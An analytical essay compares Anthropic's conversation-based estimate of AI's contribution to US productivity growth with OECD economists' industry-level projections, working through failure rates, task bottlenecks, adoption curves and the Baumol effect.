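Anthropic sells the product it is measuring, and a large estimate helps sell it, which is a reason to check the work carefully. Anthropic has made some checking possible by publishing its prompts and listing its method's weaknesses. It also lowered its own estimate two months later. But outsiders cannot rerun the time estimates, because the conversations are private.

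Claude estimated three of the inputs: the time a task takes without AI, the time it takes with AI, and how workers divide their week. A large sample averages out random errors in these estimates, but not errors in the same direction. In a check against records of software work, Claude tended to overestimate how long tasks take. If it overestimated the time without AI by 50% on every task, the true speedup on a typical task would be 3.3 times instead of 5, and the estimate for the economy would fall from 1.8 to about 1.35 points a year.

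## What happens to the 1.8 points when AI's failures and bottlenecks are counted?

On 15 January 2026, twelve days after McCrory's talk in Philadelphia, Anthropic published a lower estimate, with McCrory as one of three lead authors. Counting the tasks on which Claude fails reduced the 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for people who use the Claude.ai chat service, and to 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Also counting the parts of each job that AI does not speed up reduced the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8.

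### Counting the failures

The original calculation treated every conversation as a success. For the new one, Appel and colleagues had Claude read each transcript and judge whether the AI had completed the task. The success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% in the business records. Part of the gap is probably because a chat user can correct Claude and try again, while each business record contains only one request and one answer.

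AI failed more often on longer tasks. In the business records, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. Success fell much more slowly on Claude.ai. If that trend continued, it would reach 50% only for tasks of about 19 hours.

To account for failures, Appel and colleagues multiplied the gain on each task by its success rate. A fivefold speedup, for example, has a logarithm of 1.61. With a success rate of 67%, that gain falls to 1.08, which is equivalent to a 2.9-fold speedup. Success rates on Claude.ai did not differ much between simple and complex tasks, so the total falls in about the same proportion, from 1.8 points to 1.2. The business figure fell to 1.0, a slightly smaller drop than a 49% success rate would suggest, so Claude must have succeeded more often on the tasks that carry the most weight in US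 wages.

The original estimate of 1.8 points came from Claude.ai conversations, and the comparable new figure is 1.2, a cut of one third. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had cut its forecast roughly in half, and Appel and colleagues describe the change in similar terms, but that description fits only the business figure.

The adjustment is probably too small, because it leaves out the time lost on failed attempts. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, and a third of attempts fail. If the worker discovers each failure only at the end and then does the whole task by hand, the average time is 12 minutes plus a third of an hour, or 32 minutes. That is a speedup of 1.9 times instead of 2.9. If every task worked this way, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7.

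Appel and colleagues explain in a note that their method fits a task made up of smaller steps, where workers use AI only on the steps it can do. Experienced users may come close to working this way, and a failed draft is often still of some use. The true figure is likely between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

Another problem is that Claude grades its own work. The researchers compared its verdicts with a person's on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted as feedback, and they claim only that the measure is directionally accurate. A conversation that leaves the user with a plausible wrong answer could easily count as a success. Because people tend to bring Claude the work they expect it to handle, the success rates are probably too high for an estimate that assumes universal adoption.

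### Tasks that hold up the rest of the job

A teacher who prepares lessons in half the time still spends the same number of hours in the classroom. Classroom teaching is a bottleneck task, one that AI does not speed up and that limits the gain for the whole job.

How much of a job AI can speed up depends on which tasks it covers as well as how many. People use Claude for half of the tasks in a microbiologist's job description, but not for the laboratory work that takes up most of the time. They use it for only two of a data entry worker's nine tasks, but one of those is reading and entering data, which is most of the job.

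The original calculation gave bottlenecks little weight. It used an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that people can make up fairly easily for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Appel and colleagues recalculated the gain for each occupation with other elasticities and then added up the occupations as before. The formula in their notes amounts to this:

speedup of the job = (w₁ × s₁^ρ + w₂ × s₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

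Here w is a task's share of working time, s is its speedup (1 if AI does not help) and σ is the elasticity. Suppose AI makes half of a job five times faster and leaves the other half unchanged.

1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. The faster half contributes 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1, and the other half contributes 0.5. The sum is 0.6, and 1 ÷ 0.6 gives a speedup of 1.7 for the whole job.
2. With an elasticity of 1, ρ is zero and the formula turns into the logarithmic rule of the original study. The speedup is the square root of five, or 2.2.
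3. With an elasticity of 1.5, ρ is one third. The cube root of five is 1.71, so the sum is 0.5 × 1.71 + 0.5, or 1.355. Its cube is 2.5.

The elasticity matters even more when AI greatly speeds up a small part of a job, which is closer to the typical case in Anthropic's data.

| Elasticity | Half the job, five times faster | A tenth of the job, ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times the output | 1.10 times |
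| 1 | 2.2 times | 1.26 times |
| 1.5 | 2.5 times | 1.39 times |

In the right-hand column, lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.5 removes more than half of the gain. The estimate for the whole economy falls similarly, from 1.8 points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9. At an elasticity of 1.5, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6, because workers can specialize in whatever AI does best. The business data produce the lower figure at 0.5 and the higher figure at 1.5, because business use is concentrated in fewer tasks.

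Once bottlenecks are counted with an elasticity of 0.5, also counting failures lowers the Claude.ai estimate only from 0.9 to 0.8 points. When slow tasks limit a job, it hardly matters whether AI does the fast ones ten times faster or five. If bottlenecks are this tight, eliminating AI's failures would add only about a tenth of a point a year, and larger gains would have to come from AI that can do more kinds of tasks.

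The formula's bottlenecks are tighter than they look because it keeps the hours spent on each task fixed. The worker in the example therefore produces five times as much of one thing and no more of the other. Real workers would move some time to the slower half. If they moved enough to do both halves in the old proportions, an hour's worth of work would take 36 minutes (6 for the fast half and 30 for the slow one), and output would rise to about 1.7 times its old level.

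That is what the formula gives at 0.5. So when workers can shift their time freely, 1.7 is the worst possible outcome, even if the two halves cannot replace each other at all. For the economy, given Anthropic's time savings, this makes 0.7 to 0.9 points a reasonable lower limit for the estimate after counting bottlenecks *within* jobs. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks between industries, known as the Baumol effect.

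### How precise is 1.8?

The cutoff for rare tasks affects the estimate most. In the January sample, the estimate is 1.8 points if a task is counted only when it appears in at least 200 conversations, and about 5 points if the minimum is 15.

Appel and colleagues have a defense of the higher cutoff, which is that a task must be about equally common to count in both studies. In the first study, a task had to appear in 15 of 100,000 conversations, or 0.015%, and 200 in a million is 0.02%. This is a sensible way to compare two samples, but it doesn't explain why 0.015% was the right level to begin with, and nothing about the economy changes when a task's share of Claude conversations crosses 0.02%.

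Five points a year would leave output per hour about 65% higher after a decade, compared with 20% for the original estimate. The speedups in the January data were mostly around nine to twelve times, so AI would have to transform tasks that account for about 22% of US wages to reach 5 points, compared with about 8% for 1.8 points. Neither share is absurd, but the 5-point figure counts a task in full based on just 15 conversations in a million.

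The cutoff also affects the bottleneck results. A task that appears 190 times in the sample counts as one that AI does not speed up at all, and if the elasticity is low, it holds back the rest of the job. Some bottlenecks in the calculation, like time in the classroom, are real, but others exist only because of the cutoff. A lower cutoff would also raise the 0.7 to 0.9 points.

The table converts each result to TFP by multiplying by a labor share of 0.6.

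| Calculation | Labor productivity, points a year | TFP, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Failures counted | 1.0–1.2 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Bottlenecks counted (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7–0.9 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Failures and bottlenecks counted | 0.6–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Easy substitution (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2–2.6 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Rare tasks included | about 5 | about 3 |

The highest figure is about eight times the lowest, although every row describes AI models and usage from the autumn of 2025. The decimal in "1.8" is misleadingly precise, because Anthropic's data are compatible with anything from about half a point to several points a year, depending on the assumptions.

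Some rows are more plausible than others. AI clearly fails sometimes, so the original estimate is too high on that count. Easy substitution within jobs would require firms to reorganize work so that people spend much more time on what AI speeds up. That may happen eventually, but it is a strong assumption for the whole decade. Leaving the cutoff aside, 0.6 to 1.2 points is a more defensible estimate from the conversations than 1.8.

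### What evidence is there on the elasticity?

Appel and colleagues showed results for a range of elasticities rather than choosing one, and there is little evidence for preferring any single value.

In September, Korinek and colleagues, including McCrory, chose an elasticity of 0.5 for their 2030 scenarios, following earlier work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. That value goes back to a 2019 estimate by Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates based on occupations range from below one to above one. Charles Jones, a co-author of the scenarios, and Christopher Tonetti assume a value below 0.5, based on how easily capital replaces labor.

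None of this directly measures how easily one task can replace another within a job. Managers and machine operators may be poor substitutes in the economy as a whole, but we can infer little from that about whether an accountant who prepares tax forms faster can usefully prepare more of them and hold fewer meetings.

The same 0.5 also has a weaker effect in the September scenarios than in the January formula, because the scenarios let employers move labor between tasks. When half of a job becomes five times faster, output rises to 1.9 times its original level in the September scenarios and 1.7 times under the January formula. A reader who takes 0.5 from the September paper and looks up the matching result in the January paper will overestimate the bottleneck.

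Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which has gone much further than most companies in adopting AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which McCrory co-authored, studied the company's own staff. By August 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

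This supports a low elasticity in one respect, since six times as many agent hours did not produce six times as much finished work. It also exposes a gap in the January formula, which uses a fixed list of tasks and so leaves out new work that AI creates. Such work was part of the bottleneck at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees there building tools to monitor their agents. However, Anthropic is an unusual firm whose staff have the skills and the incentive to find ways around such limits.

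Bottlenecks slow growth but can raise wages. Appel and colleagues cite an argument by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that automating part of a job can raise workers' income because the remaining tasks become more valuable. For example, a home inspector might charge $400 for an inspection that takes two hours at the house and two hours of writing. In an eight-hour day, the inspector can complete two inspections and earn $800. If AI does the writing, the inspector can complete four. Even if competition pushes the price down to $250, the inspector would earn $1,000 a day.

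The result depends on demand, because the inspector would earn less than before if the price fell below $200 or if few people wanted the extra inspections. The benefit also ends if a machine can inspect the house too, because no human task is left to become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb assume bottlenecks rather than measure them, so their argument is not independent evidence for a low elasticity. But it does mean that a disappointing growth figure and rising pay in jobs exposed to AI could have the same cause.

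McCrory later noted, at a Harvard forum in September, that Claude had not automated every task in any occupation, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Every occupation therefore still has tasks that could become bottlenecks. Whether they limit output depends on how far people can work around them, which a count of automated tasks doesn't measure.

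### Has Anthropic updated the estimate for stronger models?

Anthropic has not published an updated calculation since January. The figures of 1.0 and 1.2 points are still based on conversations from one week in November 2025, just before the company released Claude Opus 4.5. Two later reports in the same series examined how people use Claude but did not revisit the growth estimate.

The first, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), appeared in March and analyzed conversations from February. It found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was still 3 to 4 points between users working on the same kind of task. People may learn to use AI better over time, in which case an estimate that holds their skill constant is too low. Or people who had little success may have given up before the sixth month.

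The same report shows why success rates alone are a poor guide to progress. As more casual users signed up, questions about sports and products became more common, and the average wage attached to Claude.ai tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Success rates can rise because people ask for easier things, or stay flat while models improve if users give them harder work.

The June report dealt with long agent tasks. In it, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and that its methods had to change. For example, a typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, produces one from a single instruction. The report's main findings, which include no growth estimate, concern daily rhythms of use, the things people make with Claude, and a survey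 in which over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the series still dated its last update 26 June.

Long agent tasks are hard to fit into the original method. If an agent completes ten hours of work and the user spends ten minutes giving instructions and skimming the result, the measured speedup is 60 times, with a natural logarithm of 4.1. A few such tasks could raise the economy-wide estimate substantially. But ten minutes would be too low if someone later had to check the work properly, as the experience of Anthropic's own staff suggests. A new estimate would need to track what happens after the session ends, which was already a weakness of the method when the average task took 17 minutes.

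The September scenarios come closest to a revision, and they use a much smaller gain per task. Korinek and colleagues started from field trials and from firms at the forefront of AI use, rather than from the time savings in Claude conversations. They estimated a gain per task of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms in mid-2026, which they point out is about a quarter of the 1.6 in the original study. If that gain replaced the 1.6 and everything else in the original calculation stayed the same, the 1.8 points would fall to between 0.3 and 0.5.

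This cut is larger than the one for failures, and the two should not be combined, because a trial that measures finished work already includes the time lost to failed attempts. McCrory is an author of all three calculations, and the change suggests that by September he and his co-authors considered trials a better guide to current gains than Claude's own estimates, at least for this purpose.

The scenarios then assume better AI. Even in the extreme one, the gain per task reaches only 0.80 by 2030, half of what Claude estimated from conversations in 2025. GDP growth in the year to 2030 ranges from 2.4% in the modest scenario to 15.4% in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues consider all the scenarios possible and assign them no probabilities, so there is no central figure to replace the 1.8 points.

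According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities improve, how quickly it spreads and how large the gains are in each sector it reaches.

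## How did the OECD economists arrive at 0.3 to 0.9 points?

Anthropic started from records of how people use its own product. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief instead combined published trials, ratings of job tasks and the history of older technologies. In the article that came out of the Philadelphia session, published in May 2026, Filippucci and colleagues divide the US economy into 65 industries. For each one they multiply three numbers:

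gain in TFP over ten years = gain on exposed tasks × share of tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

If AI could help with 50% of an industry's tasks, 40% of its firms used AI and the gain per task was 30%, the industry's productivity would rise by 50% × 40% × 30%, or 6%, over the decade. A larger model then combines the industries and lets prices, spending and jobs adjust.

The formula resembles Acemoglu's but leaves out the labor share. In their brief on the G7 economies, Filippucci and colleagues explain that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and office space, so they count the time saved as a saving on all inputs. This makes sense for desk work but less so for a telecoms company, whose cables cost the same no matter how quickly its staff write reports. Multiplying by Acemoglu's labor share of 57% would lower the range from 0.3–0.9 points a year to about 0.2–0.5.

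### A gain of 30% on each exposed task

The first input is the same in every industry. In the article's appendix, Filippucci and colleagues take it from seven studies. Four cover customer service (Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues), professional writing (Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang), consulting (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues) and everyday texts such as emails (Matthias Haslberger and colleagues). The other three, by teams led by Peng, Cui and Gambacorta, cover programming.

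| Work | Date of the experiment | Reported gain | As extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2020–21 | 15% more output | 15% |
| Professional writing | 2022 | 40% less time | 67% |
| Consulting | 2023 | 39% better answers | 39% |
| Everyday texts | 2023 | 29% less time | 41% |
| Programming (Peng) | 2022 | 56% less time | 126% |
| Programming (Cui) | 2022–23 | 26% more output | 26% |
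| Programming (Gambacorta) | 2023 | 53% more output, in logarithms | 70% |

The reported gains average 37%, or 31% without the programming studies, which tend to find large effects but measure them imprecisely. Filippucci and colleagues settled on 30%.

They consider this relatively conservative because a worker who needs 40% less time can produce 67% more per hour. Converted this way, the seven studies average about 55%. The appendix gives 57%, which doesn't match the figures in its own column. But the model that combines the industries uses logarithms of productivity, which makes the conversion matter less. In logarithms, the four studies outside programming average 33%, so 30% is only slightly low.

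The consulting figure is an odd inclusion because it measures the quality of answers rather than the amount of work done, on a task the researchers chose as within AI's abilities. Leaving it out would hardly affect the result, since the non-programming average would only fall to 28%, based on the three remaining studies. A bigger limitation is that all seven experiments were over by the end of 2023, so the projection, published in 2026, assumes that AI saves no more time per task than it did then.

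### Which tasks count as exposed

The second input comes from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of O*NET tasks, which Acemoglu also used. Filippucci and colleagues use two versions of these ratings. The baseline version covers what language models could do in 2023, and the expanded version adds tasks that those models could speed up with additional software. For example, a model may be more help in reconciling a company's accounts if software lets it read the ledger.

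In finance, information technology, publishing and professional services, 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed, depending on the version. In farming, mining and construction the range is about 10% to 30%. The five most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the US economy.

Even the expanded version keeps the underlying models at their 2023 level. The AI agents that Anthropic's staff were using in 2026 are well beyond the capabilities on which the ratings were based, so the exposure figures are probably too low for office work. The gap matters less for farming or construction, where most of the unexposed tasks are physical.

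### How quickly firms adopt AI

The third input, adoption, is the only one that is a projection. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses AI regularly in its core business functions, but not if it only uses AI for occasional help with an email. The formula requires the share of firms that use AI on *every* exposed task. The surveys don't measure that, so Filippucci and colleagues substitute the share that use AI in core functions.

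This substitute can overstate or understate AI use. A bank that uses AI only to detect fraud counts as if it used AI on all its exposed tasks. A law firm whose lawyers often consult a chatbot on their own initiative may count as not using AI. The formula also assumes that 40% of firms produce 40% of an industry's output, which is too low if large firms adopt first.

To project adoption, Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI will spread along an S-shaped curve, as earlier technologies did. Few firms adopt at first, then many do so in quick succession, and growth slows again once most have adopted. Each scenario follows the pace of an older technology. The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of slides, gives the increases in adoption that serve as benchmarks:

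- **Slow:** electricity, up 23 percentage points.
- **Medium:** computers and the internet, up 40 points.
- **Fast:** mobile phones, up 60 points.

The count of years starts when a user-friendly version of the technology appears: the electric motor for electricity, the IBM PC for computers, and ChatGPT for AI. By 2034, about 30% of US firms have adopted AI in the slow scenario and about 60% in the fast one.

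The fast scenario rests on the weakest comparison because the mobile phone data measure adoption by individuals rather than businesses. Someone who buys a phone can use it the same day, while a firm needs time to build AI into its core functions. As evidence for fast adoption, the OECD slides show that the quality-adjusted price of using AI models has been falling about as fast as the prices of computing and computer memory once did. Lower prices remove one obstacle, but companies still have to reorganize to use AI.

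The scenarios differ in exposure as well as speed, since the slow one uses baseline exposure and the other two use expanded exposure. In the team's first paper, the low scenario combined 23% adoption with baseline exposure and gave 0.25 points of TFP growth a year. The high scenario combined 40% adoption with expanded exposure and gave 0.6 points, which is 2.4 times as much. Higher adoption accounts for a factor of about 1.7 and expanded exposure for the remaining 1.4.

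The 23% in the low scenario comes from the history of electricity and equals Acemoglu's profitable share by coincidence. Both estimates also use nearly the same saving per task, so neither input explains why 0.25 is more than three times Acemoglu's 0.07. In proportional terms, about half of the gap comes from dropping the labor share. Most of the rest comes from higher exposure and from counting the benefits that one industry's savings bring to its customers.

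### Results by industry

This table applies the formula to the ends of the exposure ranges, with the same adoption rate in both industries.

| Industry and scenario | Calculation | Ten-year gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, slow | 30% × 10% × 30% | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| Farming, fast | 30% × 30% × 60% | 5.4% | 0.5 |
| Finance, slow | 30% × 50% × 30% | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| Finance, fast | 30% × 80% × 60% | 14.4% | 1.4 |

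The session abstract on the American Economic Association's website lists productivity gains ranging from 0.1 percentage points in farming, fishing and mining to 3 points in information technology, finance and professional services. It describes these gains as "cumulative", but they must be annual. If the industries with the largest gains gained only 3% in ten years, or 0.3 points a year, the whole economy could not gain 0.9 points a year.

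*The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier article by Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the same team, supports this reading. It estimates gains over ten years of 1–2% in manual industries and 15–20% in knowledge-intensive services. The range for manual industries equals 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, in line with the 0.1 in the abstract.

The 3 points a year are harder to explain because they are at the limit of what these inputs allow. With a gain of 30% per task, an industry can gain at most 30% in a decade, even if AI helps with every task and every firm adopts it. The figure is best read as an extreme value for the most favored industry, in a scenario where knowledge-intensive firms adopt AI much sooner than others. With the same 60% adoption everywhere, finance gains about half as much.

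### The Baumol effect

Uneven gains across industries can slow growth in the economy as a whole. If AI makes legal advice cheap, people will not necessarily want much more of it, and they may spend the savings in industries that AI has barely improved. Those industries then make up more of the economy and lower its average growth. This is the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967.

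A hypothetical economy has 100 workers on equal pay, 50 in legal services and 50 in care homes. AI doubles what each legal worker produces but doesn't change what each care worker produces. If people kept dividing their spending equally between the two services, total output would rise by 41%.

Now suppose that legal services and care are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5. The outcome depends on whether workers can change industries:

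1. If nobody can move, legal output doubles and care output stays the same. To sell that much legal work, firms have to cut its price by three quarters relative to care. The share of spending that goes to legal services falls from 50% to 33%, and total output rises by 33%.
2. If workers can move, about nine of them switch to care. Legal output rises by about 66% and care output by 17%. The relative price of legal work falls by only half, its share of spending falls to 41%, and total output rises by 37%.

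The same calculation with other elasticities shows when the effect becomes serious.

| Elasticity | Total gain if workers can move | Total gain if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 17% |

At an elasticity of one there is no Baumol effect. Below one, the loss stays modest as long as workers can move, and it is large only if demand is inflexible *and* workers are stuck. (Above one, the effect reverses, because people spend a larger share of their money on whatever has become cheaper.)

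Moving workers into the slow industry helps, even though a common way of breaking down productivity statistics counts such moves as a drag on growth. Filippucci and colleagues show in the appendix that this breakdown omits changes in prices. Keeping everyone in legal services produces more legal work, but the extra work is worth so little that the fall in price outweighs the added volume. When workers move to care instead, the time saved on contracts goes to looking after more people.

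Slides by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, also titled *Miracle or Myth?*, give the real example of US computer and electronics manufacturing, where TFP rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007 while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. The share fell little relative to the productivity gain because people bought far more computing power as it became cheaper. Demand for tax advice or contracts may respond less to lower prices.

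### Adding up 65 industries

The full model extends the two-industry example in two ways. First, it includes trade between industries. A bank that processes loans more cheaply can charge farms less, so farms benefit from AI even if they never use it. Filippucci and colleagues therefore give each industry a weight that reflects its sales to other businesses as well as to households. Second, the model adds elasticities, which measure how easily firms can replace one input with another. Most of these come from earlier research, and the starting shares come from official tables of what industries buy from each other.

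The OECD economists used a general-equilibrium model, in which prices in all markets adjust together until supply matches demand. The total gain combines the direct gains in each industry, the benefits passed along supply chains, and the Baumol effect, which is usually negative.

In the published article, the Baumol effect stays small if either demand is flexible enough or workers and capital can move freely. This is partly because AI's productivity gains are small enough to change prices much less than a doubling of productivity would. Suppose productivity rises by 15% in a quarter of the economy and by 1% everywhere else. With spending shares constant, the total gain is 4.3%. With an elasticity of 0.2, it is 4.2% if workers can move and 3.7% if they cannot, so even the worst of these cases removes only about a seventh of the gain.

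The Baumol effect would be stronger if gains were larger and more concentrated. In one scenario from 2024, the gain on exposed tasks in the most exposed industries is 100% instead of 30%, demand is inflexible and nobody can move between industries. The Baumol effect then reduces the total gain by a third. Another scenario keeps the same frictions but combines AI with robots, so that physical work benefits too. The effect disappears in that scenario because productivity no longer rises mainly in offices.

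The assumption that workers move freely between industries is reasonable over a decade, though not over a single year. Few lawyers will retrain as carers, but industries can also shrink as people retire and graduates choose other careers. The assumption is less reasonable for buildings and equipment. Labor and capital are a single input in the model, so an office tower can become a care home as easily as a new graduate can choose a different job.

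### From 0.6 to 0.9 in two years

The top of the OECD range has risen since the first paper, and some of the published figures are for TFP while others are for labor productivity. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief converted TFP gains into labor productivity gains by multiplying by about 1.5, a little less than the 1.67 that a labor share of 0.6 implies. The last column of this table uses the same multiplier.

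| Published | US range, points a year | Measure | As TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| Spring 2025 | 0.3–0.7 | TFP | 0.3–0.7 |
| June 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labor productivity | 0.3–0.9 |
| January 2026 | 0.3–0.9 | TFP | 0.3–0.9 |

The OECD's 2024 range for labor productivity had a maximum of 0.9 points, as did the range for TFP presented in Philadelphia. Someone who remembered the 2024 figure could have concluded that the OECD had changed nothing, although its most optimistic TFP estimate had risen by half.

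The increase came from higher assumed adoption. The 2024 paper assumed that 23% or 40% of US firms would use AI after ten years. For the June 2025 paper on the G7, Filippucci and colleagues made different countries' adoption surveys comparable and updated the projected paths, which raised the US range to 30–60%. The 30% gain per task stayed the same but was explained differently. The G7 brief describes it as the average of the three most precise estimates, the OECD's slides describe it as the average of the four most precise, and the 2026 appendix describes it as close to the average without programming.

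Most of the increase at the top comes from the mobile phone comparison. The June paper's medium scenario, which follows the adoption of computers and the internet, gives at most 1 point of labor productivity a year, or about 0.7 points of TFP. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) has the same upper limit. Readers who doubt that companies will rebuild their core functions around AI as quickly as people bought phones have reason to treat 0.7 as the upper end.

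The range presented in Philadelphia matches the June 2025 range for the United States when both are expressed in TFP terms. The 2026 article breaks the projection down more finely by industry and explains more clearly when the Baumol effect matters.

### Why Italy and Japan gain less

The G7 paper projects 0.4 to 1.3 points of labor productivity growth a year for the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan. One reason is that the five industries most exposed to AI make up about 25% of the economy in the United States and 23% in the United Kingdom, but only around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany, which rely more on manufacturing or personal services.

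The other reason is adoption, which Filippucci and colleagues expect to reach 30% to 60% of firms by 2034 in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. These gaps come from differences in adoption today, which can widen when adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose 7% of firms in one country use AI now and 60% will in ten years. If a second country starts at 3.5% and follows the same curve a few years behind, it will reach about 42% by then. The gap would grow from 3.5 points to 18, then shrink as both countries approached full adoption.

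The starting adoption rates are also uncertain. Japan and the United Kingdom had no comparable survey figures, so Filippucci and colleagues estimated current adoption there from digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries. The contrast between the two countries therefore comes partly from those estimates.

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extends the projections to all OECD and G20 countries and measures real income per person, which also depends on the prices a country pays for imports and receives for exports. In the medium scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 points a year, depending on the country. A country where few firms use AI can still gain by importing cheaper software and financial services. But if it also exports such services, its firms will have to compete with foreign rivals whose costs have fallen, and they will need to adopt AI to keep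 their customers.

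## Why do the two projections differ?

Most of the gap between McCrory's and Schief's projections disappears when both are expressed in the same unit. But their inputs differ greatly, and swapping a single input between them can change either projection by a factor of about five.

### The projections on one measure

To convert between the two measures, Anthropic uses a labor share of 0.6 and the OECD economists use a multiplier of about 1.5.

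| US estimate | Labor productivity, points a year | TFP, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, failures counted | 1.0–1.2 | 0.6–0.7 |
| OECD, fast adoption | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| OECD, medium adoption | about 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| OECD, slow adoption | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The highest estimates differ by 0.2 points in total factor productivity (TFP) and 0.5 points in labor productivity. The labor productivity gap is larger partly because Anthropic and the OECD use different labor shares to convert TFP into labor productivity. With Anthropic's labor share, the OECD's 0.9 points of TFP would become 1.5 points of labor productivity instead of 1.3.

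These differences are worth a lot of money. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), a blog post, puts US GDP at about $32 trillion and calculates that an extra 1.3 points of growth would add $416 billion in the first year. On the same basis, 1.8 points would add $576 billion.

Anthropic's estimate after counting failures, 1.0 to 1.2 points, falls inside the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3, but the two projections agree less than this overlap suggests. The OECD range mostly reflects uncertainty about how many firms will adopt AI, while both of Anthropic's figures assume that every firm will. With the OECD's adoption rates of 30% to 60%, Anthropic's estimate would fall to between 0.3 and 0.7 points.

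### What a saved hour is worth

The two teams also disagree about what AI saves when a worker finishes sooner. Suppose AI lets a firm's accountants do 10% more work in the same hours. Anthropic would treat this as a 10% gain in labor productivity, which implies a 6% gain in TFP. Filippucci and colleagues also count a saving on equipment, so they would treat it as a 10% gain in TFP, which implies a gain of about 15% in labor productivity.

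Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge the other interpretation in a note to their paper on trade. It would lower the top of their range to about 0.5 points of TFP. If Anthropic adopted the OECD's interpretation, its 1.8 points would be a TFP gain, equal to about 2.7 points of labor productivity.

If both teams interpreted saved time in the same way, Anthropic's figure would be twice the OECD's highest. The newspapers that printed 1.8 next to 0.9 compared two different measures, but the ratio happened to be about right.

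### The inputs side by side

Neither team has published a comparison of this kind, so the two shares of work in this table and the calculations after it are rough estimates based on each team's published work.

| Input | Anthropic, original estimate | OECD, fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per task | 80% less time (1.61 in logarithms) | 30% |
| Share of work affected | about 11% of wages | about 50% of tasks |
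| Adoption after ten years | 100% | 60% of firms |
| Failed attempts | not counted | partly included in the trial results |
| Tasks without data | no gain | 30%, if raters judged the task exposed |
| AI models assumed | autumn 2025 | experiments from 2020–23, exposure based on 2023 models plus extra software |
| What saved time frees | labor | labor and capital |

The OECD's 50% comes from the same kind of division that gave Anthropic's 11%. A gain of 0.9 points a year adds up to about 9% over ten years, and 9% ÷ (30% × 60%) is 50%.

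The OECD inputs fit together reasonably well. The appendix by Filippucci and colleagues supports the 30% gain, and the exposure and adoption figures come from their related papers. Their paper on trade estimates that just over 30% to 60% of tasks are exposed to AI with extra software, depending on the country. A figure of 50% is plausible for the United States because it has a large share of knowledge-intensive services. Dividing in the same way for the slow scenario gives 33%, also within the published range of 20% to 40% for AI without the extra software.

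In the OECD projection, Filippucci and colleagues count a task as exposed only if AI could make it at least 50% faster, but they assume an average gain of 30% on those tasks. If "50% faster" means 50% more output per hour, the gain is at least 0.41 in logarithms, and using 0.41 would raise the top of the range from 0.9 to 1.2 points. The lower figure is defensible because the raters judged what AI *could* do, while the trials measured what people achieved with it. Anthropic's original estimate has no comparable discount.

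Adhikari compares Anthropic's January calculation with Acemoglu's and argues that both cover roughly 18% to 20% of US wages, so the speedup per task explains the whole difference. That can't be right for the 1.8-point figure, which corresponds to only about 8% of wages at the speedups in the January data. A share of 18% to 20% fits the higher result of about 5 points, which includes rare tasks. Anthropic's main estimate therefore covers much less of the economy than the OECD's.

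### Similar totals for different reasons

Imagine 100 hours of work, spread across the economy in proportion to wages, after ten years of adoption. With Anthropic's inputs, AI cuts 11 of those hours to about 2, saving 9. In the OECD's fast scenario, AI cuts 30 hours (half the tasks, in 60% of firms) to about 22, saving 8.

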